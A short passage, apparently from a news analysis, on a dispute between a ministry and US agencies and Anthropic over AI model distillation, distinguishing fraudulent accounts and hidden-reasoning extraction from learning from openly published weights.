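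But the ministry is answering a broader accusation than the one the Americans made. Anthropic and the US agencies accept that distillation itself is legitimate. They object to fraudulent accounts and to the extraction of reasoning that a provider chose to hide. Nvidia did not have to do either to learn from Chinese models, because their developers had published the weights. However, the agencies have not released the evidence outsiders would need to judge how much of the conduct they describe took place.
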